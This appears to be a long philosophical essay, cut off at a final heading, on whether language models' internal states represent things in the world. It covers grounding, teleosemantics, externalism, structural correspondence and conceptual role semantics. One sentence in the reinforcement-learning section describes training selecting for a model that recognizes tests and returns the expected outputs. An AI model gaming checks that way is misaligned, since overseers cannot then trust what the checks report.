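Developers usually train a language model in stages, each with its own standard of success. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token of existing text, and its loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that came next. If a document claims that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, the model gets a lower loss by predicting "Moon", although the claim is false. Coelho Mollo and Millière call next-token prediction the model's proximate function. They distinguish it from ultimate functions, such as describing the world accurately, which a model might serve by predicting tokens.

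Preference tuning uses people's judgements about which of two answers is better. One method, direct preference optimization, minimizes

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left( \beta \left[ \log \frac{p(y_w)}{p_0(y_w)} - \log \frac{p(y_l)}{p_0(y_l)} \right] \right),$$

where $y_w$ is the answer that the rater preferred, $y_l$ is the other one, $p$ and $p_0$ are their probabilities under the model now and before tuning, $\beta$ controls how far the model may drift, and $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. At the start the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred answer becomes twice as likely and the other half as likely, then with $\beta = 1$ the loss falls to 0.22.

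The world affects this formula only through the rater's choice of $y_w$. Tuning will favour states that help the model give true answers if raters check the facts, and states that help it sound right if they go by impressions. In practice raters do some of each, so "true" and "looks true to the rater" apply to the same answers in most of the data, much as "cat" and "cat or fox" did in the app for cat owners. They differ only where the raters were mistaken, and in those cases training rewarded the false answer.

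In reinforcement learning on tasks, an automatic check can replace the rater, for example by testing whether a program works or whether a robot arm picks up a cup. Success then depends on what the program or the cup does, not on what anyone thinks of the answer. This is the clearest route to functions that concern the world. In a 2026 summary of their paper for the Brains blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière mention Google's Gemini Robotics, which learned from images, language and records of movement together. Some of its internal states persist because they helped it choose actions that had the right results. But if a model can pass a check by recognizing the tests and returning the expected outputs, training will select states that track the tests.

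### Bender and Koller's octopus

Many language models learn only from text. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that such a system could not learn what any of that text means. They used "form" for the observable side of language, such as marks and sounds, and "meaning" for the relation between those forms and what speakers intend to communicate by them. Speakers' intentions usually concern things outside language, and text contains only the forms, so on this argument more text doesn't help.

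Bender and Koller illustrated this with a story. Two English speakers on separate desert islands send each other telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A superintelligent octopus, which knows no English, taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering one of the islanders itself. The islander uses "coconut" to talk about coconuts, but the octopus has never come across one and has no way to connect the signal to it. They thought the islander would eventually notice the substitution, for instance after asking how to build a coconut catapult.

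Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that the prediction about catapults has held up badly, because language models often give sensible answers to this sort of question. They therefore strengthen the story so that the islanders never notice the switch. Even then, the octopus's messages seem to get all their meaning from the islanders. Some philosophers reply that relations between words are enough to give words meaning. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that most representations need a connection to the world, and argue that language models can have one.

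### The vector grounding argument

Their question comes from one the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked in 1990. Someone who knows no Chinese and has only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary can look up one string of characters and find others, but can never learn what any of them stand for. A language model works with vectors instead of characters, but it seems to be in the same position.

Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five ways out of this position that people call "grounding". Four of them link representations to other representations, which may be sensory images, other words, what another speaker has in mind, or entries in a database. We can then ask how those representations came to be about anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière make an exception for words like "and", whose meaning may consist entirely in the inferences they allow. They conclude that a model needs referential grounding,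 the connection between a representation and the thing in the world that it stands for.

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (revised 2025, published 2026) gives two conditions for this connection in its published abstract. The system's states must have the right causal and informational relations to the world, and a history of selection must have given them the function of carrying that information.

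For the causal condition, they argue that text carries traces of the world because people living in it wrote the text, and that a model trained on text is one more link in a chain of testimony. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because they heard about it from others, who had heard about it from others. The two philosophers concede in their 2026 summary that models differ substantially from animals in depending completely on such chains.

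Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, argues that an internal state may correlate with the word "coconut", but the word correlates poorly with coconuts, because people so often talk about things that are absent, past or imaginary. A further problem is that the weights are fixed once training ends, so a model that has learned that Paris is the capital of France will be in the same state even if France moves its capital. The state carries information about France only in the sense that different facts would have led to different text, and so to different weights. In this respect it is more like a memory than one of Dretske's gauges, since my memory of a street doesn't change when somebody repaints the houses. A memory can still represent the street, so the model's state may still meet the causal condition,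 but the relevant correlation is between the world and the training.

The condition about selection is harder to meet, and their main argument that models meet it comes from preference tuning. They imagine judges who rank pairs of answers only by how much truth and falsehood each contains. Tuning on these rankings strengthens states that help the model give true answers, and what makes an answer true is usually outside language. The model may still make mistakes, since a state can have a function and fail to perform it. They acknowledge in a footnote that the argument applies only to subjects the rankings cover. For example, tuning on questions about cooking wouldn't obviously give a function to states about uranium.

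Jumbly Grindrod objected in 2024 that it would be odd if such a marginal procedure gave language models meaning, when pre-training is what makes them impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive and having meaning are separate matters. A simple animal's edge-detecting neurons can represent edges, while a far more complicated system might represent nothing. This reply answers the objection as Grindrod put it. It also fits some theorists' view that the most recent selection matters most in determining function. On that view, feathers that once kept animals warm now have the function of flight.

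They argue more tentatively that pre-training can be enough in some domains. There are far more ways to describe a situation than situations, so a model with limited capacity can often predict text better by keeping track of the situation than by memorizing sentences. The sceptic in Beckmann and Queloz's paper argued against representation on similar grounds. For a teleosemanticist, this reasoning supports representation, provided that the network uses the state that tracks the situation, because it explains why training favoured that state.

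Their best example is Othello-GPT, a small transformer that learned only to continue lists of moves in the board game Othello. Neel Nanda and colleagues found directions in its activations that encode whether each square is empty, the current player's or the opponent's. When they changed a square from the opponent's to the current player's in this encoding, the model's predictions changed to suit the altered board. This is good evidence that the model keeps track of the board and uses the result to predict moves, but weaker evidence that a model trained on text can represent the world outside it. The training games were generated by a program that chose legal moves at random, so there was no physical board. The rules also fix the position on an Othello board once the moves are given, whereas no text fixes the position of a real cat in this way.

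They also suggest that a model might acquire short-lived functions within a single prompt. Given a few examples that match colour words with numerical coordinates, a model can work out the task and apply it to new words. Some researchers think it does this through a process resembling gradient descent inside its layers. But the weights don't change, and the resulting state lasts only as long as the prompt, so it is much less clear that anything has persisted because of its success.

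The argument implies that cameras and bodies matter less than people tend to assume. CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with their captions, is a poor candidate for referential grounding because its training rewarded only this matching. SayCan used a language model to break instructions into steps for a robot, but nobody retrained the language model on how the steps turned out, so connecting it to a robot added nothing to what its states represent.

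A commenter on the Brains blog, Wojciech Kryszak, asked how any of this differs from the controller that keeps an oven at a set temperature. An engineer tunes the controller until it works, so its states also persist because they produce successful behaviour. Teleosemanticists can accept that such a controller has states with very simple contents, but then having content is unremarkable, which is close to Ramsey's complaint about the word "representation".

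The argument also does not settle which contents a model's states have. In the 2025 revision, Coelho Mollo and Millière dismiss traditional worries about determinacy as misguided, and in the 2026 summary they allow that a model's contents may not match human concepts at all. If they are right, some states in a language model are about the world, but a unit that an engineer labels "cats" may represent something we have no word for.

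### Whether the connection is borrowed

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, objects that teleosemantics loses its force when applied to language models. The theory was convincing for animals like the frog, which went hungry if its detectors misfired, but training selects language models for producing adequate language. Cojocariu argues that a model is connected to the world through human raters, who know about it. The model's causal relation to cats therefore lies in its history, whereas a frog responds to a fly that is in front of it.

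The complaint about raters is weaker than it looks, because selection can depend on a person's judgement and still produce states that are about something else. A handler who trains a sniffer dog uses her knowledge of where she hid the drugs to decide when to reward it. The dog's connection to drugs is still its own, and it learns to detect drugs because she rewarded it when they were present.

However, Cojocariu has found a real difference between the dog, which can smell the drugs, and a text-only model, which has nothing comparable. The example of uranium only partly answers this objection. People who know about uranium from books also know about metal, heat and illness from experience, and one could argue that their borrowed knowledge depends on what they know from experience. The two sides disagree about whether a system could have *only* borrowed connections, and an example in which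 some connections are borrowed doesn't settle that. The objection is weaker against models that learn from the results of their own actions.

Cojocariu himself thinks that grounding is something organisms achieve. A child who learns the word "cat" already has a connection to cats through her encounters with them, and the word attaches to that connection. He adds that any theory of referential grounding only produces more language about grounding, which can't be grounding itself. That argument would count equally against theories of other processes. A description of digestion doesn't digest anything, but it can still be correct about what digestion requires.

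### Reference inherited from a community

In 2024, Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen defended a more direct account of how a language model's words could refer to things in the world. They drew on externalism, the view of Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam that what a word refers to depends on things outside the speaker's head. For example, many people know of Giuseppe Peano only as the man who first stated certain axioms of arithmetic. Richard Dedekind stated them earlier, but these people still refer to Peano when they say "Peano", because their use of the name descends from uses that go back to him. The words in a language model's training text have histories of this kind. Mandelkern and Linzen argued that if these histories are enough for our words to refer, they may be enough for a model's words too.

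Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, replies that a word's history does not in general ground its reference. The history of "water" explains why English speakers use it for H₂O and not for a chemical that merely looks like it. But explaining a contrast like this can take less than explaining the fact itself. If Ann bought a lottery ticket and Bob didn't, that explains why Ann won rather than Bob, but not why she won. Similarly, history might explain why a word refers to one thing rather than another once something else has ensured that it refers at all.

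One candidate for that something else is the speaker's intention. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* argues that many expressions could have several meanings, that speakers' intentions select among them, and that language models have no such intentions. According to *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026), Koch (2025) defends inherited reference in a more limited form. He thinks a model can inherit reference for proper names and certain basic terms, through a mechanism that sustains it from the training data onwards.

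Mandelkern and Linzen's argument, even if correct, applies only to the words a model outputs. A photocopy of the sentence "Peano was Italian" is about Peano, but no part of the photocopier represents him. Language models, unlike photocopiers, write new sentences, so there is more to explain, but the explanation might not involve any internal state that is about Peano. The engineer can't learn what her unit represents from the history of the English word "cat".

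### Maps inside the model

If an internal state can't represent Rome by correlating with it, perhaps it can do so by its position among other states. A structural correspondence pairs internal states with things in the world in a way that preserves some pattern of relations. In symbols, it pairs each state $a$ with a thing $f(a)$ so that a relation $R$ holds between states $a$ and $b$ exactly when a relation $S$ holds between $f(a)$ and $f(b)$, where $R$ and $S$ may be different relations. For example, rats have neurons called place cells, each of which is most active when the rat is at a particular location. Cells for neighbouring locations tend to be active together, so being active together corresponds to being close in space. In several models of route planning, rats use this correspondence to find the shortest way to a goal.

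Researchers have found similar arrangements in language models. Abdou and colleagues (2021) compared the activations that colour words produced in three models with a standard three-dimensional map of how people perceive colours. Words for similar colours tended to produce similar activations, and the match was modest but statistically significant. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) used a simple classifier to read the locations of places and the dates of events from the activations of larger models. Activations for an event tended to lie between those for earlier and later events.

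Williams warns that correspondences like these are cheap. Lisbon, Madrid, Rome and Athens run from west to east, and four numbers can come in 24 orders, two of which match the map if we allow it to run in either direction. In a layer of 4,096 units with random activations, we should therefore expect about 341 units to put the four cities in the right order. With 20 cities there would almost certainly be none, so a good match over many places is unlikely to be a coincidence. (This assumes that nobody has searched for a combination of units that fits.)

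The structure of text may mirror the structure of the world. Writers tend to mention neighbouring cities together, so the model's activations might match the map only because they reflect which names occur together in text. The model would then represent patterns of words, and geography would have no part in explaining what it does. This is the distance problem again, because text is closer than the cities themselves in the causal chain that leads to the activations.

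Williams's condition for real content is that the system exploits the correspondence with the world in a way that explains its success at a task. He adopts Lee and Calder's summary, which says that success must depend on how closely the internal structure resembles the things that matter for the task. A map meets this condition if walkers using it get lost more often as it becomes less accurate. For a language model, the right task is hard to identify. If the task is only to predict text, a correspondence with text would explain success just as well as a correspondence with the world. If the task is to tell a user which of two towns is nearer, a correspondence with geography more plausibly explains success, especially for towns that are close together but that writers seldom mention together. Williams concludes that text-only models might represent the world in this way, and that whether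 they do is an empirical question. That seems right given the colour and place results, since finding an arrangement in a model doesn't show what the model uses it for.

### Swampman and the untrained copy

Teleosemantics makes content depend on the past. In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by chance, rearranging its molecules into an exact copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks, talks and greets Davidson's friends, but it has no history of evolution or learning. On most teleosemantic theories it therefore has, at least at first, no functions and no thoughts about anything. Many people find this hard to believe, because Swampman would behave just as Davidson would have.

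Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a machine version. One language model is trained in the usual way. Another starts with random weights that, by chance, are identical to the trained model's, so the two give the same outputs with the same probabilities for every prompt. They accept that the untrained model represents nothing, because it has no history that makes some of its outputs successes and others failures. They add that brief training would begin to give the untrained model functions.

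In another of their cases, a model that has only been pre-trained happens to end up with the same weights as a model that also had preference tuning. Its states would have whatever content pre-training can confer but would lack the content that the other model's states got from tuning, even though an engineer could not tell the two files of weights apart.

A defender of history-based theories can say that we attribute content to explain success, and that the untrained model has no past success to explain. But if it started answering questions about uranium correctly, we would want to explain those answers, and we would give exactly the same explanation in terms of its activations as we give for the trained model. To that extent, the example favours theories on which content depends on what a system can do now. However, training history gave us a fairly good basis for saying which answers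 are mistakes, and these theories have to find another.

The coincidence will never happen, but less clear-cut cases already do. Developers sometimes make a new model by averaging the weights of several trained ones. No step of training produced the averaged weights, although training produced each set that went into the average, and the developers keep only the averages that work well. Ordinary copying is easier for the theory to handle, since a copy has its weights because training selected the original's. But networks with identical weights give identical results under every probe and intervention, whatever their histories. If content depends on history, an engineer needs to know how a network was trained as well as what is in it, and for many released models only the weights are public.

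## Theories that derive content from use

Use-based theories start from what a state does, so most of them would treat a trained network and its accidental copy alike. They disagree about which effects matter. According to conceptual role semantics, a state gets its content from the inferences it takes part in. Success semantics appeals to the conditions under which a system's actions succeed, and interpretivism to whichever interpretation makes the best sense of the system as a whole. (Millikan's theory also looks downstream, but it counts only the effects that explain why the state is there.)

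### Inference, action and interpretation

Suppose someone has a mental symbol, AND. When she accepts both P and Q, she infers P AND Q, and when she accepts P AND Q, she infers both P and Q. Chalmers uses this example in *Inferentialism, Australian-Style* (2021) to explain the view that AND means conjunction because of its role in such inferences. Nothing in her surroundings has to correlate with conjunction, so the approach suits logic and arithmetic, where information-based theories struggle.

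Words for animals can work the same way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics* gives the example of the concept *vixen*, which someone has if she is prepared to infer that a female fox is a vixen and that a vixen is a mammal. Block's *Semantics, Conceptual Role* (1997) points out that a thought's role also includes what it would have led to in other circumstances.

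The nearest thing to an inference in a network is a transition from some activations to others. The cat unit would represent cats if its firing raised the activation of units for "mammal" and "whiskers", lowered that of a unit for "dog", and combined with a state for "on the mat" to produce one for "a cat is on the mat". These labels are only for convenience. The theory has to describe the whole pattern without them and then explain why the unit's place in it corresponds to cats. A unit whose only effect was to make the word "cat" more likely to come next would have a much more limited role in inference and would not represent cats.

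For Block and Gilbert Harman, the relevant inferences are those a system is disposed to make. Robert Brandom instead appeals to the inferences it *ought* to make, by the standards of a community whose members hold each other to what they say. His theory can therefore count a network that infers "reptile" from "cat" as mistaken, whereas on Block and Harman's view the network may just have an unusual concept. But it isn't clear that anyone holds a single unit, or even a whole network, to such standards. As Chalmers notes, Brandom also denies that thoughts have truth conditions over and above their inferential roles, so his theory would not give the engineer the kind of answer she wanted.

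Success semantics goes back to Frank Ramsey, who wrote in 1927 about a chicken that refuses to eat a certain kind of caterpillar. Refusing is useful to the chicken if the caterpillars are poisonous, so we can treat its behaviour as a belief that they are. In 1990, J. T. Whyte developed the idea into a theory on which a belief's truth condition is whatever guarantees that actions caused by the belief will satisfy the agent's desires.

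Suppose the engineer connects her network to a cat flap, which unlocks whenever the cat unit fires. Unlocking the flap succeeds if there is a cat outside and fails if there is a fox, so on this theory the unit's firing means that a cat is outside. This result depends on our assumption that the purpose is to let cats in. If the purpose were to shelter any small animal, unlocking the flap for a fox would also succeed. The theory therefore needs an account of what gives the system its desires. Ryder describes David Papineau's answer, which is that a desire is for the effect that evolution or learning selected it to produce. The disjunction problem may then return for desires, since selection may have favoured several effects.

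Another difficulty is that a true belief doesn't guarantee success. In one of Ryder's examples, someone correctly believes that the sun is 93 million miles away, wants to jump to it, and fails. Papineau can reply that this person also had a false belief about how far he could jump, and that success follows only if all the beliefs behind an action are true. This reply doesn't cover a meteorite that knocks an ice cream out of someone's hand, because nobody buying an ice cream has beliefs about meteorites. Likewise, the latch on the flap might be frozen. Unless we want the unit to represent "there is a cat outside and the latch isn't frozen and there are no meteorites", we have to accept a condition that falls short of guaranteeing success.

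Interpretivists begin with the whole system. In 1974, David Lewis asked how we could work out what a man called Karl believes, desires and means if we knew everything about him as a physical system. Donald Davidson had set a similar task the year before, but allowed the interpreter to use only facts about behaviour. For Daniel Dennett, having a belief consists in its being part of the interpretation that best predicts one's behaviour. In the cat flap example, the system admits cats over a month, along with some foxes at dusk. We could interpret it as aiming to admit cats and sometimes mistaking foxes for them, or as aiming to admit cats at all hours and about 60% of foxes at dusk. The first interpretation gives it a more intelligible aim, so the foxes count as mistakes.

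Interpretivism explains error well, but it explains less about what the unit represents. On Dennett's version, two systems that behave alike have the same beliefs, whatever their parts are doing. Lewis's version can use facts about a system's internals, and Chalmers describes a variant for AI in which the interpreter starts from a network's structure, weights, activations and history. The unit would then represent cats if the best interpretation of the whole network assigned it that content. Ryder reports the objection that interpreting something already involves having beliefs, so the theory can't explain how beliefs get their content in the first place.

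### Meaning without reference

Conceptual role semantics offers an answer to Bender and Koller's thought experiment about an octopus that had learned how people use the word "coconut" without encountering a coconut. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reply that Bender and Koller assumed without argument that meaning requires reference. For example, "justice" is meaningful although there is no object to point to. We can also understand "aphid-sized accordion" although none exist, and we can reason that if there were a King of San Francisco, he would live in the Presidio.

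Their best example is the postage stamp. We can imagine stamps of clear glass, stamps larger than a house for very large parcels, and ants that use pheromones as stamps. Nobody learned the word by encountering all of these, or even by considering them, so it is hard to see how a connection with past stamps could determine which things count as stamps. All of these share a role. Someone pays for a stamp and attaches it to a letter so that the letter will be delivered. When credit cards became a new way to pay, we knew at once that we could use them to buy stamps.

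They argue that text can teach these roles because people's concepts produced the text. Similarly, an astronomer can work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity produced those movements. They also cite a mathematical result that one can sometimes reconstruct the geometry of a many-dimensional system from a record of just one dimension, so we should be cautious about the intuition that text is too poor a source. They conclude that models have "likely already" acquired some aspects of meaning, and that reference is one optional part of a word's role. The octopus lacks the part that concerns what coconuts look like, just as people who had never heard of hydrogen lacked part of the role of "water".

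If content depends on role, we have to look at how a model's internal states relate to each other to tell whether it has content. Its architecture, its training data and the fact that it predicts words aren't enough to tell us. This is the most useful part of Piantadosi and Hill's argument for interpretability, but most of their evidence is less direct. Much of it concerns tasks that models could do by 2022, and much of the rest concerns similarity, such as the finding that colour words lie in roughly the right arrangement. Similarity leaves out inferences that are part of a word's role. "Cat" and "dog" are close together in most models because people write similar things about them, but a large part of the role of "cat" is that nothing is both a cat and a dog.

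Later findings are mixed. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a study in which Musker and Pavlick (2023) gave GPT-4 stories about improvised tools and asked whether each was, for example, a mop. As with people, its answers depended more on the object's structure and how someone used it than on why someone had made it. This is the sort of role the postage stamp argument leads us to expect, although Musker and Pavlick did not claim that it showed what was happening inside the model. However, Berglund and colleagues found a "reversal curse" in language models of the time, which could learn from training that A is B and still fail to say that B is A. Someone who knows who Ann's mother is but not who that woman's daughter is has an odd grasp of *mother*. The models could usually reverse a fact that was in the prompt, so the concept seems to have had a fuller role in how they used the prompt than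 in what they had stored.

Many of today's models also learn from images, so the octopus no longer describes them well. Piantadosi and Hill would say that the images enrich roles that text had already given a meaning. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports a 2022 survey in which researchers in language processing were evenly split on whether a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. It also describes Ellie Pavlick's view that researchers should settle the question by studying the models' representations, not by thought experiments alone. The evidence seems to me to favour Piantadosi and Hill's modest claim that language models have states with rich conceptual roles. Two old problems in philosophy count against their stronger claim that having the right relations between concepts allows one to determine what those concepts refer to.

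### Plus and quus

In a 1982 book on Wittgenstein, Saul Kripke defined a function called "quus":

$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x < 57 \text{ and } y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If someone has only ever added numbers below 57, her answers fit quus as well as they fit plus, so they don't determine which she meant. Ryder describes two people who both answer "5" to 57 + 65. One means plus and has made a mistake, while the other means quus and is right. If one of them later changes her answer to 122, we might say that she has corrected herself, but we could equally say that she meant quus and has replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

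Suppose a network gives the correct answer for every pair of numbers below 1,000, a million sums in all. Its answers also fit a version of quus that differs from plus starting at 1,000. The engineer can rule this version out by asking for 1,000 + 1, but another version differs starting at 10,000, and so on. The network can take only inputs of limited length, so in principle she could test every one. But if the network gives wrong answers for numbers of more than 12 digits, the complete record of its answers fits a strange function perfectly and addition only with errors. Going by the record alone, we would have to say that the network never makes a mistake.

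Looking inside a network works better. Goldstein and Levinstein describe work by Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023), who trained a small transformer on modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks. The network turned each number into a position on a circle and added by rotating. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. They add up to 420 degrees, which is a full turn plus 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. Early in training, the network had memorized answers, scoring 100% on the sums it had trained on and poorly on others. It then learned to rotate, and eventually lost the memorized answers.

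The rotating mechanism favours plus over quus, because a network that computed quus would need another part to detect large numbers and switch the answer to 5. An engineer can look for that part, and if it isn't there, she knows how the network will handle sums that nobody has tried. A table of memorized answers, by contrast, doesn't favour plus over quus for any sum outside the table.

But Kripke was asking which answer would be correct, and a mechanism only determines which answer the network will give. A network that adds by rotation with limited precision makes errors when two numbers are too close together on the circle. We can describe it as adding with rounding errors, or as computing without error a different function that has those answers as its values. The first description is much simpler, and defenders of simplicity say this makes it the right one. Lewis similarly replied that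 some meanings are better candidates because they are more natural, and that plus is more natural than quus.

These replies deal with quus but not with every rival to addition. A processor that stores numbers in eight bits gives 44 as the sum of 200 and 100, because it starts again from 0 at 256. Addition that wraps around in this way is natural, and it is also the simplest description of the circuit. An engineer who knows the full algorithm can say exactly when the sum will wrap around, but she also needs to know what the processor is for to say whether 44 is a mistake. It would be one in a shop's till, where someone needs the real total.

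### Cats and cherries

Hilary Putnam's problem, from a 1981 book, concerns what words refer to. He showed how to reinterpret "cat" so that it refers to cherries and "mat" so that it refers to trees, in the circumstances that actually obtain, while "A cat is on a mat" keeps its truth value in every possible situation. The general recipe is simple. Let an interpretation $I$ assign an object $I(n)$ to each name $n$ and a set of objects $I(F)$ to each predicate $F$. Take any permutation $\pi$, a reshuffling that sends each object to exactly one object and leaves none out, and define a new interpretation $J$ by

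$$J(n) = \pi(I(n)), \qquad J(F) = \{\pi(x) : x \in I(F)\}.$$

Then $J(n)$ is in $J(F)$ exactly when $I(n)$ is in $I(F)$, so every sentence of the form "$n$ is $F$" keeps its truth value. The same construction works for relations and more complex sentences.

For example, suppose a world has only three animals: Tom the cat, Rex the dog and Fay the fox. The permutation sends Tom to Rex, Rex to Fay and Fay to Tom. "Tom" now refers to Rex and "cat" applies only to Rex, so "Tom is a cat" is still true. "Dog" now applies only to Fay, so "No cat is a dog" is also still true. Every inference that was good before is still good, but a unit that represented cats under $I$ represents dogs under $J$.

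Knowing the algorithm doesn't help us choose between the two interpretations, because both fit exactly the same weights, activations and outputs. They differ only in how they pair the network's states with things outside it. Alternatives to plus, by contrast, at least suggest different mechanisms to look for.

An experiment by Patel and Pavlick (2022), which Goldstein and Levinstein also discuss, comes close to a practical version. They showed GPT-3 grids of 0s with a single 1, along with examples that named the direction of the 1, and it went on to name directions it had seen no examples of. It could also do this when they rotated the grids, so that the words no longer matched ordinary left and right. The model's relations among direction words seem to have fitted either arrangement, and the examples settled which one was in force. (It may simply have treated the rotated words as a code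 for the ordinary ones, in which case what they referred to in its own states never changed.)

The obvious reply to Putnam is that a unit's content also depends on what causes it to fire: photographs of cats activate the cat unit, and photographs of cherries don't. Putnam answered that this only adds another sentence to our theory, and that we can reinterpret "causes" as easily as "cat". Lewis and others objected that the constraint is causation itself, however we interpret the word. This objection seems right to me for networks, since an engineer can swap the photographs and see whether the unit still fires. But accepting it means giving up on explaining reference by inference alone, and it brings back the problems of information-based theories, such as the foxes and the fur.

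Naturalness can also help rule out permuted interpretations, because most permutations would make "cat" refer to an arbitrary collection of objects. It helps less where the world has a symmetry. A mirrored map or a rotated grid is as orderly as the original, so the two can be distinguished only through some contact with actual places or directions.

### Holism and fine-tuning

Conceptual role semantics also has to specify which inferences determine a thought's content. If they all do, the theory is holistic, and hardly any two thinkers share a thought. Ryder imagines two people who believe that a puppy is black. One of them also thinks that Jung was a fraud and that dogs' hair consists of protein. Her belief about hair affects what she would infer about the puppy, and that belief is connected to the rest of her beliefs. On a strictly holistic theory, the two people therefore don't both believe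 that the puppy is black.

The problem is worse for language models, because fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, often changes many weights slightly. Nearly all the effects of the cat unit's firing will change a little, as will their own effects. Strictly speaking, the model may then have none of the contents it had before, even if the examples were all about cooking. Developers could not say that fine-tuning had corrected a false belief about vaccines, because the old belief would have disappeared whether or not they had corrected anything. A team that had labelled a unit "deception" would have to work out its content again after every update.

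Holists usually reply that similar contents are good enough. Suppose we list 20 inferences that the cat unit supports, and fine-tuning changes one of them. The unit's roles before and after then overlap by 95%. But counting the other 19 as unchanged assumes that the state for "mammal" still means the same, which a holist can't take for granted. With a fine-tuned model, we can avoid this circularity by matching units by their position in the network. Two models trained separately have no such matching, and may not even have the same number of units. Jerry Fodor doubted that anyone could define the right measure of similarity, and there is no agreement on how much similarity would be enough.

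Chalmers prefers the alternative, molecular inferentialism, which counts only some inferences. For instance, the step from "vixen" to "female fox" might count, while the step to "raids dustbins" might not. Ryder lists the standard objections: few words have definitions, and W. V. Quine argued that there may be no real boundary between inferences that belong to a word's meaning and those that reflect beliefs about the world. A network's weights don't mark such a boundary, so the engineer would need a principle for drawing one.

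Fodor and Ernest Lepore also objected that if contents are roles, it is hard to explain how we understand new combinations of familiar words. For example, the role of "pet fish" doesn't seem to follow from the roles of "pet" and "fish", since a typical pet is a cat or a dog, a typical fish is a trout, and a typical pet fish is a goldfish.

### Twin Earth

Putnam argued in 1975 that what we think about depends partly on our surroundings. He imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is a different compound, XYZ, which looks and tastes like water. Oscar on Earth and his twin are alike inside, apart from the water in their bodies, but Oscar's thoughts about what he calls "water" are about H₂O and his twin's are about XYZ. If Putnam is right, externalism is true of thoughts as well as words.

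Twin Earth could also have animals that look exactly like cats but share no ancestors with them. An engineer there could train a network on photographs that match ours pixel for pixel and end up with the same weights. If externalism is correct, the unit in our network would represent cats and its counterpart would represent twin-cats, although no test on the networks themselves could reveal any difference.

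A short-armed theory counts only what happens between a system's inputs and its outputs, so it has to give the two units the same content. William Rapaport accepts such a theory for computers in *Holism, Conceptual-Role Semantics, and Syntactic Semantics* because it explains how an agent understands language from its own point of view. Critics object that too many systems can have the same short-armed roles. With enough water pipes, someone could reproduce the causal pattern inside a person who thinks that it is raining, but the pipes wouldn't represent rain.

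On a long-armed theory, a state's role includes its connections to things in the world. Harman's theory, which he called nonsolipsistic and which opens *Excerpts of articles on conceptual role semantics*, is long-armed. It can distinguish the two units because only one of them has any connection with cats. But it has to rely on actual connections as well as dispositions, because either network would respond to either animal.

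Two-factor theories keep both kinds of role and assign them different jobs. Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, distinguishes narrow meaning, which depends only on what is in the head, from wide meaning, which includes what a person refers to. If you and I each think "I am in danger of being run over", our thoughts have the same narrow content, and we both jump out of the way. Their wide contents differ, because mine is about me and yours is about you. Narrow content can still help to determine reference, because it works as a function from a context to a referent. For "water",

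$$f(\text{Earth}) = \text{H}_2\text{O}, \qquad f(\text{Twin Earth}) = \text{XYZ}.$$

Ryder mentions a doubt about whether narrow content deserves the name, given that it is neither true nor false until a context is supplied.

Chalmers describes three ways an interpreter could deal with externalism when reading an AI system's beliefs from its internals. She can include facts about the environment, though it may be hard to say in advance which ones are relevant. She can limit herself to narrow content, which may be enough for many purposes. Or she can use the facts she knows about the environment and otherwise use descriptions, such as "the clear liquid around here" in place of "water".

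How good these replies are depends on what she wants to know. Narrow content is enough to predict whether the flap will open, because the two networks will always behave alike, but to find out whether the flap is letting in cats, she has to look outside the network. The description "around here" is also unclear for a language model, which may run in several countries at once and learned from text written in many more. It probably has to mean something like "where the training data came from", which makes the training history matter again.

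### Combining information and use

In *Inferentialism, Australian-Style*, Chalmers suggests that work on these theories stalled in the mid-1990s because the ones that suited perception failed for abstract concepts, and the others left contents indeterminate under permutation. He credits the recent revival to two-tier theories. Robbie Williams's 2020 book, *The Metaphysics of Representation*, for example, keeps Neander's theory for perception and adds an upper tier of interpretivism for everything else. Adam Pautz puts conscious experience in the lower tier, which would make a network's contents depend on whether it is conscious. Chalmers prefers inference to interpretation for the upper tier.

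Fixing the contents of lower-level states blocks Putnam's reinterpretation. Suppose the network has states for fur, whiskers and pointed ears, which get their contents from the information they carry. If we reinterpret the cat unit as representing cherries, the step from "furry, with whiskers and pointed ears" to the unit's firing becomes a bad inference, because cherries have none of these features. We can no longer repair it by reinterpreting "furry" as well.

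Rudolf Carnap suggested in 1955 how the upper tier might work. An investigator can find out what a speaker means by "horse" by presenting cases, in pictures or in words the speaker already understands, and recording which ones the speaker judges to be horses. The engineer can do this with the cat unit, but she will get the same answers as before, including the 60 foxes. Chalmers accepts that the method has to idealize away people's mistakes. One way to do this for the network is to give it more information, such as a second photograph of the same fox, taken in daylight. If the unit then stops firing, its first response was a mistake by the network's own standards. If it keeps firing, we have some reason to think that it represents something broader than cats. This test requires no knowledge of the network's past, but it works only for a network that can take in further evidence about the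 same animal.

The lower tier is harder to identify in a model that has only ever received text. The obvious candidates are states that carry information about tokens, but then everything above them might be about words too. Chalmers calls the question of whether such models' attitudes concern words or the world "tricky", though he thinks the models can at least represent the world's structure. A model that takes images has a more plausible lower tier, but nothing in a transformer separates perception from cognition, since every layer adds to the same residual stream. An early-layer state for edges presumably belongs in the lower tier and a state for democracy in the upper tier. The cat unit responds to photographs and also affects what the network concludes about mammals, so on a hybrid theory the engineer would need evidence about both its causes and its effects.

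## Turning the three criteria into tests

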